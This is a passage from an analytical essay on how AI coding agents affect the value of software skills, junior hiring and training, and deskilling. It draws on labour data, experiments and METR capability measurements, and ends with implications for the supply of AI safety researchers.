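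The gap between the most and least exposed young workers is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, it was only about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data over the same period. But the two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Many developers work in these industries, so the discrepancy matters less for software than for the economy as a whole. The monthly household survey is too small to resolve the discrepancy, with only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 each month.

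The best-known result against large effects comes from Denmark. According to Crane and Soto's summary, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found little sign that using generative AI had changed workers' wages or employment. This conflicts less with the American evidence than it seems to, because American base pay hasn't moved much either and total employment in exposed occupations has grown. Comparing workers by whether they use AI can also miss people who were never hired, and it will understate the effect if companies that don't yet use AI are already hiring less because they expect to use it. The Danish study also came out before the latest widening of the American gap. It is still good evidence that widespread use of AI need not quickly lower the pay of people who have jobs.

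Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their revised study, that neither their paper nor any other single study is definitive. That seems right. Hiring of beginners in exposed occupations has fallen, and neither interest rates nor the end of the pandemic boom explains the drop well. AI is a likely cause, but its share of the 19% shortfall could easily be half or less. Comparisons of occupations within the same companies are consistent with that, showing a shortfall of about 7% for the most exposed young workers. This shortfall was smaller, and could be due to chance, under the stricter sample rules used in 2025.

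### What pay says about depreciation

The market value of experienced software workers has not fallen so far. If their skills were losing 15% of their value a year with nothing to replace the loss, their pay would have fallen by more than 40% in three and a half years, and no dataset shows a drop close to that size. But pay is a poor measure of how fast a particular skill is losing value, and a skill could lose considerable value while base pay stays stable.

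One reason is that a salary pays for several skills at once. The invented developer from earlier earns $50,000 for writing code and $50,000 for design judgement. If the price of the first fell by 20% and that of the second rose by 20%, total pay would not change, but a developer who could only write code would be much worse off. Experienced developers have also spent these years learning to work with AI, so their pay reflects the net rate of depreciation rather than the gross rate.

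Employers also rarely cut base salaries. They can instead give smaller raises or reduce bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay for many software engineers but are not included in the ADP salary data. There is a small sign of smaller raises among people who stayed with the same employer, whose base pay, after inflation, grew more slowly in exposed occupations than in others.

Outdated skills may not reduce workers' pay until they lose their jobs, as with the displaced workers Braxton and Taska studied, and few people in exposed occupations have been leaving their jobs since 2022. Some developers may therefore be earning salaries that no other company would now pay them.

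If skills are losing value, the pay of new hires should show it sooner, because a company has no existing salary to maintain when it hires someone. Among older workers starting new jobs, base pay rose slightly faster in exposed occupations than in others. This is probably the best evidence that experienced workers' skills have kept their value. But it covers only people who found jobs, and companies that hire half as many engineers as before can choose those with the most current skills.

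Beginners' losses hardly appear in pay data, because someone who isn't hired has no salary to measure. As with Flash programmers, the value of beginners' training depends on the chance of finding work as well as on the wage. If pay is unchanged but 19% fewer young people hold exposed jobs than otherwise would, the group's total income from those jobs is also 19% lower. Spread over the 43 months since November 2022, this is a loss of about 5.7% a year. This estimate covers all exposed occupations, counts the whole gap as a fall in the value of beginners' skills, and excludes what they earn from the same skills in other work. With the education adjustment, the loss would be roughly half as large.

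## Skills that fade or never form when AI does the work

Pay figures don't measure whether developers could still do their work without AI. An experienced developer who leaves the coding to AI may lose skill through lack of practice, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls "deskilling". A beginner who does the same may never acquire the skill, which it calls "never-skilling". The evidence on beginners is stronger. In several randomised experiments, people who let AI produce the answers learned less. The best-known study of experts losing skill has serious weaknesses, and a later trial did not find the same loss.

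### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. They then took a quiz without AI. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model but could already write complete solutions to both tasks.

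The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The time saving was small partly because of how the experiment was designed. In a pilot with 20 people, those with AI were clearly faster because the others lost time on basic Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the main experiment. At work, where nobody supplies such hints, AI would probably save more time.

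The largest gap in scores was in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls them mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced developers can also learn less when they use AI to work with a tool that is new to them.

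How people used the assistant mattered a great deal:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
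| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been better or keener learners to begin with.

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic who objects that the experiment is about learning something new, not about programming in general. That is fair, and knowledge of one library also loses value quickly. The debugging result would matter more if it carried over to other code, which the experiment did not test. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, because people using a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask.

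InfoQ also describes a ten-week experiment from 2024 by Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, in which 32 students learned React, a web framework. Students who relied more on AI to write and debug code got lower grades, but using it for explanations was not clearly linked to lower grades. Weaker students may have relied on AI more because they needed more help.

### When AI helps people learn

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments outside programming, which show that AI can also speed up learning. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. The tutor raised their practice scores by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam.

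In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But more effort from the learner isn't always better. In another trial, students who received only reflection questions revised their work less often than students who also got direct advice.

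These results are evidence against any fixed estimate of how much AI harms learning. The effect depends on whether the learner still does the thinking, although Fan notes that no experiment has randomly assigned that directly. Companies that run AI assistants can observe millions of conversations but not what users can do afterwards, while the experiments cover at most about a thousand people each. Fan also cites a study by Yao of competitive programmers, whose ratings measure skill. Heavy reliance on AI predicted smaller gains for programmers who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not for those who used it as a complement.

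### Do experts lose skill?

The main evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on certain days.

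The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, so the doctors were busier and the mix of patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the two periods.

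Two other figures in the study make lost skill a less convincing explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI switched on, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the system helps at all, something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in the second period. The doctors also had plenty of practice without AI, performing 648 unassisted examinations, only 18% fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when the system was off. Such a change of habit might reverse much faster than skill lost through disuse.

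In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still cope when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The margin of error excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate. However, this trial also lacked a comparison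 group, and it would have missed any decline in spotting smaller polyps.

Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while the AI was on. After it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no better than at the start, so they had not learned much from using it.

Skills may take longer to fade than these studies lasted. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on accountants who had relied for more than ten years on an automated system that didn't use AI. When they lost access to it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

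The evidence on experienced programmers covers how much they practise their skills rather than how good they are. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), engineers reported breaking problems into parts less, using debugging tools less and reading less documentation when they use AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that more developers were refusing to join a study because they did not want to work without AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, about a quarter of participants used AI despite a warning not to.

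These studies suggest that programmers now get much less unaided practice, but none tested whether experienced programmers have become worse. The Greek teachers' loss of about 4% a year shows that skills can fade even when people keep practising a little, but teaching may be a poor guide to programming.

### Why firms might stop training juniors

Beginners also need someone to teach them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), an interview study, describes software teams that start newcomers on small, clear tasks, move them to larger ones and finally ask them to find and solve a problem. AI can now do many of the small tasks that newcomers start on.

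Those tasks also paid for juniors' training. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get around this by having juniors bring in income while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and much of its reason to train the lawyer.

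Garicano and Rayo (2025) model AI's effect on training mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI raises the floor, the level of knowledge at which a junior becomes more useful than AI alone. It can also raise the ceiling, the amount a fully trained person produces with AI's help. They show that training stays at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a junior at the floor.

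A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid and can leave at any time. To make staying worthwhile, the employer has to teach enough to raise the junior's output by the interest rate, r, each year. If the junior's yearly output starts at s and ends at the ceiling, c:

years of training = ln(c / s) / r

employer's total gain in today's money = s × ln(c / s) / r

Teaching more at the outset makes the junior more productive but leaves the employer less to exchange for further work. The employer gains most when the junior's starting level, s, equals c / e, where c is the ceiling. Training then lasts 1 / r years, where r is the interest rate. With a ceiling of $200,000 and an interest rate of 20%, the junior starts at about $74,000 and trains for five years, and the employer gains about $368,000.

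If AI raises the floor to $150,000, the junior has to start there, training shrinks to 1.4 years, and the employer's gain falls by 41% to about $216,000. But if AI also raises the ceiling to $245,000, the gain returns to its old level, even though the ceiling is only 1.6 times the floor. A ratio above e guarantees that training remains worthwhile, but training can also be worthwhile at lower ratios. It is most at risk when AI does nearly everything a junior can do and adds little to what an expert produces.

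In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo discusses some remedies. Juniors could agree to work for less after their training, or governments could subsidise the training. Rayo prefers that universities teach enough general principles for graduates to start above the level of work that AI can do, though this would shift more of the cost of training to students and taxpayers.

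*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that learning can suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In its model, juniors become as skilled as the expert they work for. Suppose an outstanding engineer needs ten juniors, and automation reduces this to six. The other four work for weaker engineers who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone. Output rises immediately, but the next generation has six outstanding engineers instead of ten, so later growth can slow.

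The four juniors might be willing to pay to stay with the better engineer, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future skill and can't accept a wage below zero. Automation could also have the opposite effect. If it saves the outstanding engineer enough time to run two projects with six juniors each, twelve people learn from that engineer. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but acknowledges that direct evidence on who now learns from whom is scarce. Fewer beginners have been getting jobs in exposed occupations, but that doesn't show how good their mentors are.

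### Lower skill with higher pay

Skills can decline without making people poorer. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model AI that does some tasks, speeds up others and simplifies others. In their model, workers learn only from tasks that demand more skill than they already have. If a task needs skill level 6, a developer at level 5 learns by doing it. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the developer can do the task at once but learns nothing from it.

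In the model's scenario of moderate AI progress, average skill falls, yet average wages rise by 28% and the gap between high and low earners narrows. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. The average wage gain falls to 0.3% when the model includes the cost to workers of adopting AI. Some skills may stop being needed. If AI reliably writes correct code, a developer may lose nothing by forgetting a language's syntax.

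Losing reviewing skill matters when people still have to check what AI produces. Suppose 5% of AI-written changes contain a serious error and a skilled reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Then 1% of changes reach users with a serious error. If the reviewer's skill fades and the catch rate drops to 60%, that share doubles to 2%. Better AI could more than make up for this. If only 1% of changes had serious errors, the weaker reviewer would let through 0.4%, unless the remaining errors were harder to spot.

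People can keep these skills through deliberate practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work without AI, and American regulators already require nuclear plant operators to train regularly in simulators for emergencies they rarely get to practise during automated operation. A software company could do the same, but it would pay for the lost time, and its developers could take the skill to a competitor. Unless every company is required to provide this practice, Becker's problem applies to keeping experts in practice as well as to training beginners.

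## An estimate for software skills

No study has yet measured how fast software skills lose value now that AI agents can write most code, so the calculation below is original, and its shares and rates are assumptions. Its main use is to show which assumptions lead to a small loss and which to a large one.

It splits the income from a developer's skills into three parts. Knowledge of particular tools, such as a framework or a cloud provider's services, earns 20%. Writing and testing code earns 40%. The other 40% pays for judgement, which here covers designing systems, understanding the customer's field and checking whether the work is right. If each part loses value at a constant rate, then:

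value after t years = 0.2 × e^(−at) + 0.4 × e^(−bt) + 0.4 × e^(−ct)

Here a, b and c are the yearly rates of loss for tools, coding and judgement. They are gross rates, so the result applies to a developer who learns nothing new. Because the loss is continuous, a rate of 50% removes 39% of a skill's value in the first year.

| | History repeats | Faster automation | Very fast automation |
|---|---|---|---|
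| Yearly loss, tools | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Yearly loss, coding | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| Yearly loss, judgement | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Value left after five years | 82% | 59% | 29% |
| Average yearly loss | About 4% | About 10% | About 25% |

### Where the shares and rates come from

The shares have the weakest support. Past Flash work raised freelancers' pay on other projects about two-thirds as much as other experience did, so perhaps a third of what people learn with a tool is useful only with that tool. Experience accounts for only part of pay, so a 20% share for tools is plausible. A 40% share for judgement means an experienced developer earns 67% more than a beginner with the same technical skills and no judgement. That is more than the 40% that experience adds to pay in the median American occupation, but well below what it adds for lawyers.

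The rates for tools also draw on the decline of Flash. Hourly pay for Flash work held up while openings fell by about 28% a year. The 15% rate is roughly halfway between no loss and 28%, and the 30% rate comes from counting the whole fall in openings as lost value. None of the historical cases supports the 50% rate. Knowledge of a tool would lose value that fast only if AI handled unfamiliar frameworks so well that employers hardly cared which ones a developer knew.

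The 4% rate for coding is the top of the range that most studies find for a whole education, and it is close to what Greek teachers lost each year while waiting for a post. The 20% rate comes from the earlier example in which an AI tool halves coding time. With a price elasticity of 0.5, demand for coding fell by 40%, which is about 20% a year if the fall takes two and a half years. At the 50% rate, coding keeps only 8% of its value after five years, as it might if companies paid people to write code by hand only in rare cases.

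The zero for judgement is based on wage and payroll data since 2022, in which experienced workers mostly kept their pay. It may be slightly optimistic, since the loss of about 1.5% a year that Kogan and colleagues project from outdated skills probably includes some decline in the value of judgement. The 10% rate is for a case in which AI also takes over much of the design and checking.

### How the loss develops

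With faster automation, tool knowledge keeps 22% of its value after five years, coding keeps 37% and judgement keeps all of it:

0.2 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.59

The total value of software skills falls by 12% in the first year and more slowly after that. It takes about eight years to halve and never drops below 40% of its starting level. If automation continues at its historical pace, halving takes about 35 years, which is most of a career. If automation is very fast, halving takes less than two and a half years.

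Judgement could also gain value as code gets cheaper. If it gains 5% a year in the faster-automation case, 71% of the total remains after five years instead of 59%. Pay data give some support for a gain of that size. Relative pay at computer systems design companies has risen 8.6% since autumn 2022. If a higher price for judgement explains all of that rise, the price has grown by about 6% a year. But hiring fewer beginners probably explains part of it, so 5% is a generous assumption.

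### Which input matters most

The estimate is most sensitive to the yearly loss rate for judgement. In the faster-automation case, raising that rate by one percentage point lowers the five-year value by about 2 points. The same increase lowers it by 0.7 points for coding and 0.2 for tools.

The coding rate is more uncertain, though, so it matters about as much as the judgement rate. Raising it from 4% to 50% while holding the other rates fixed lowers the five-year value from 77% to 48%. Changing judgement from a 5% gain to a 10% loss lowers it from 71% to 43%. Raising the rate for tools from 15% to 50% lowers it only from 64% to 56%, so a developer thinking about the next five years probably has little reason to worry about having picked the wrong framework.

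The estimate also depends on the shares, which differ between people. The table compares the developer described so far with a beginner and a senior engineer, whose shares are invented.

| Share of tools / coding / judgement | History repeats | Faster automation | Very fast automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner: 30 / 60 / 10 | 73% | 39% | 13% |
| Typical: 20 / 40 / 40 | 82% | 59% | 29% |
| Senior: 10 / 20 / 70 | 91% | 80% | 45% |

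If history repeats, a senior engineer's skills will keep more of their value under faster automation than a beginner's will. A beginner can keep a larger share by gaining judgement.

### The separate risk of losing a job

None of this includes layoffs. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of losing an established job, and that losing it lowers later earnings by 15%, about what long-serving American workers typically still lose after five years. Over three years:

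chance of losing the job = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

average loss = 0.27 × 15% ≈ 4% of later earnings

No developer in this position loses the average amount. About 73% lose nothing beyond any fall in the value of their skills, and the other 27% lose a further 15%. Under faster automation, a displaced developer who had learned nothing new would have about 50% of their original earning power after five years, compared with 59% for one who kept the job.

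That 50% counts some of the loss twice. Several studies attribute 40–50% of displaced workers' losses to changes in their old occupation, and the falling value of tools and coding already includes much of this. Removing half of the 15% to correct for the overlap puts the displaced developer at about 55% and lowers the average loss from layoffs to 2%.

A 10% chance is probably too high for established developers at present, since the payroll data show no rise in people leaving exposed occupations. At 3% a year, the average loss would be 1.3%. But past losses were about twice as large when unemployment was high, so with a 10% yearly chance during a slump, the average loss would be about 8%, and those who lost their jobs would lose 30%.

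### How fast AI has advanced on software work

Which case applies depends on how much of the work AI can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

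In August 2025, METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

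It passed that mark early. METR published new results in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, some 17 times GPT-5's horizon, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

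A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

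A more serious problem is that METR's tests are a poor guide to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mostly check. Agents do far worse on work inside AI companies. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they have roughly even odds on tasks that take at most a tenth of a work week. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

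The difference grows when the work has to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that on METR's scale the best models of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability. Company data can also understate AI's ability if staff gave it tasks that nobody could have completed. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, so it could shrink a lot after correcting for these errors and still be large.

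The companies' figures on code nevertheless show a large change in how people work. AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged production code (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). One OpenAI team built a product without writing any code by hand, and *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time.

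Surveys of developers elsewhere put AI's share of code well below Google's 75%. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) describes a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software, in which 90% of developers used coding agents every week and AI generated 47% of new code. In another survey, covering 2025, developers and their managers estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code. The survey figures are respondents' own estimates, and companies count AI-written code in different ways, so the comparison with Google is only approximate.

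AI is also taking on research work at these companies. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's agents do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### Why capability does not convert directly into wages

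The horizon grew about 17-fold in little more than a year, and experienced developers' base pay barely moved. One reason is that someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a developer 8 hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 1 hour, and the developer redoes any failed attempt by hand:

average hours = checking time + chance of failure × 8

With a 50% success rate, the 8-hour task takes 5 hours on average, and with 80% it takes 2.6. If checking takes 3 hours, a 50% success rate saves only 1 hour. An agent that can attempt week-long tasks may save little time if checking its work takes two days. Checking also requires judgement, which loses value more slowly than any other skill in the model, so some of the demand for coding becomes demand for judgement.

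METR gives a related reason why an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. Its human testers were skilled but new to each project, like contractors on their first day. A developer who knows a company's systems can often do the same work much faster, and employers pay for that knowledge. Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that a program can't score.

The share of code that AI writes is also a weak guide to demand for developers, because a large share is compatible with any amount of human work, depending on how much the total grows. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as before, according to *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026). If AI wrote 80% of it, and the engineers had previously written everything themselves, they would now be writing 1.6 times as much by hand. In practice, they almost certainly aren't, and the AI share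 is probably well above 80%. The extra code also isn't proportionally more valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures for code and experiments, and notes that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

According to Udinmwen, some researchers at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents, far more than a developer earns. Most tasks need only a tiny fraction of that. Employers have little reason to pay a person much more for code than it would cost to have an agent write it and to check the result, so that total limits coding pay. The limit can stay high for difficult code long after it has fallen sharply for simple code.

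### What other projections imply

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a report from Digital Planet at Tufts University, estimates that AI will put about 6% of American jobs at risk of being lost over the next two to five years. The share is 18% in the information industry and 55% among computer programmers. Software developers, counted as a separate occupation, have the largest projected loss of total income because they are much more numerous than programmers and highly paid.

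The programmer figure is close to the model's result for someone who mostly writes code. Under faster automation, the beginner loses 61% of their skill value in five years. The similarity is partly coincidence, since one figure counts jobs and the other measures earnings from a skill.

If 55% of jobs are lost at an even rate over five years, the yearly risk of losing a job is about 15%. If the same loss takes two years, the yearly risk is 33%. For the information industry, the corresponding risks are 4% and 10%. If the index is right, the 10% chance of layoff used above is at the high end for the industry and too low for programmers. Employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, so the risk of a layoff would be lower than these figures.

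The index may well overstate the loss. It leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, and it projects that each additional percentage point of automation reduces jobs by 0.75 points, which leaves little room for cheaper software to raise demand. But it could also understate the loss, because it relies on data about how people used AI in 2025, before agents could do days of work. It estimates a loss of between 2.7 million and 19.5 million jobs, depending on how quickly employers adopt AI, and a range this wide is reasonable given how little anyone knows.

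Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect far faster change. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, even an estimate that judgement loses 10% of its value a year is too low.

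Their forecast depends heavily on a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

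### Which case fits the evidence

Experienced developers' pay up to late 2026 fits the history-repeats case, though beginners have done worse. If the faster-automation rates had applied since ChatGPT's release, a developer who learned nothing would have lost about a third of their earning power by mid-2026. Learning could have offset much of that loss, but probably not enough to explain how well the pay of experienced new hires has held up.

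However, the years since 2022 are a poor guide to the next five. Agents that can do a day's work on a well-defined task arrived only in 2026, and most employers don't yet use them as heavily as the AI companies do. The best single estimate for the next five years therefore assumes faster automation, which should not be treated as a worst case. On this estimate, software skills lose about 10% of their value a year before new learning, or 7% if judgement gains value.

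The very fast case depends mostly on judgement, where AI is weaker but improving. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so a fall in the value of human judgement may appear in pay before it appears in any test.

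The clearest evidence would come from developers who return to work after two years away. The model implies that their skills would be worth about 8% less if history repeats, 22% less with faster automation and 45% less with very fast automation. Researchers would need to compare these developers with people returning to professions less exposed to automation, to allow for the other effects of a career break.

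A 20% yearly loss for coding would also start to look too low if the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google grew from about ten minutes to several hours. If companies began releasing important AI-written code without human review, and had no more failures than before, judgement would be losing value too. If hiring of beginners recovered while AI's share of code outside the AI companies rose well above 47%, the history-repeats case would look more likely, because it would mean that demand for software was growing fast enough to make up for the hours AI saves.

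## What this means for the supply of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers write code and run machine-learning experiments, so much of their training loses value for the same reasons a software developer's does. They also need research judgement, often called research taste, to choose promising questions, scope projects and tell good results from bad. Employers already have plenty of applicants who can run experiments but too few who can direct that work, and automated coding will probably widen that gap.

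### How people enter the field

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People commonly start with a degree in computer science or a related subject, sometimes followed by a doctorate of about five years. Others come from software jobs. Many from both groups go through a fellowship, where they typically spend a few months on a research project under an established researcher.

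Nobody has a reliable count of the fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an April review of published material on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 will finish in 2026 but cites no source. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help newcomers, of about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others. Both figures may share a source, so they don't really confirm each other. They may also double-count people who do two programmes in a year.

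According to the review, many fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure based on its author's unpublished research. If every programme admitted 3%, 2,000 places would mean about 67,000 applications, many of which must come from people who apply more than once. Someone who applied to ten such programmes would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but they aren't, because programmes look for similar people. Many programmes take fewer fellows than they have room for, so a shortage of places can't be the only reason for the low rates.

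Finding a job after a fellowship may be harder. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of 2,000 research fellows did so in 2026, 1,600 people would join a field that had little more than a thousand full-time workers the year before. The share is probably lower for less prestigious programmes, but there is no good data on them.

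Even the size of the field is uncertain. 80,000 Hours also says that nearly 1,000 people who took courses with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That would be most of the field by 80,000 Hours' own 2025 count, so one of the two figures is probably based on a looser definition.

### Too few supervisors

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many able juniors and too few senior people to guide them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so organisations with money to hire still turn people away and choose those who need little guidance. They judge this mainly by having worked with the person or by a recommendation from someone they trust. A few large organisations had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal headcount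 limits.

The organisations expected that they would need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research judgement, strategic thinking and skill at directing AI systems to become more important. Most technical teams still want people who can quickly run experiments on an established line of research.

These are impressions from interviews, mostly about technical work, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a good way to find staff. It also hasn't formally checked the accuracy of the forecasts in its 2024 report. Employers' accounts of their current shortage of supervisors are more reliable than their expectations for five years from now. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports the shortage but relies heavily on the MATS report, so it adds little independent support.

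AI could make the shortage worse even if it never replaces a supervisor. In a hypothetical example, a junior's project takes 24 weeks and needs 24 hours of a supervisor's time, mostly to decide what to try next and whether the results hold up. A supervisor with six hours a week for supervision can guide six juniors at a time. If AI does most of the coding, the project might take only eight weeks but still need 24 hours of supervision. Each junior would then need three hours a week, so the supervisor could guide only two at a time.

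With faster coding, the supervisor needs a third as many juniors but still completes about 13 projects a year. A junior who can settle some of the questions alone frees up the supervisor's time, which would explain why employers care so much about independence.

### Can AI supply the judgement?

If AI could make these decisions too, the shortage of supervisors would matter much less. Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that it can't yet do so reliably, though all were small.

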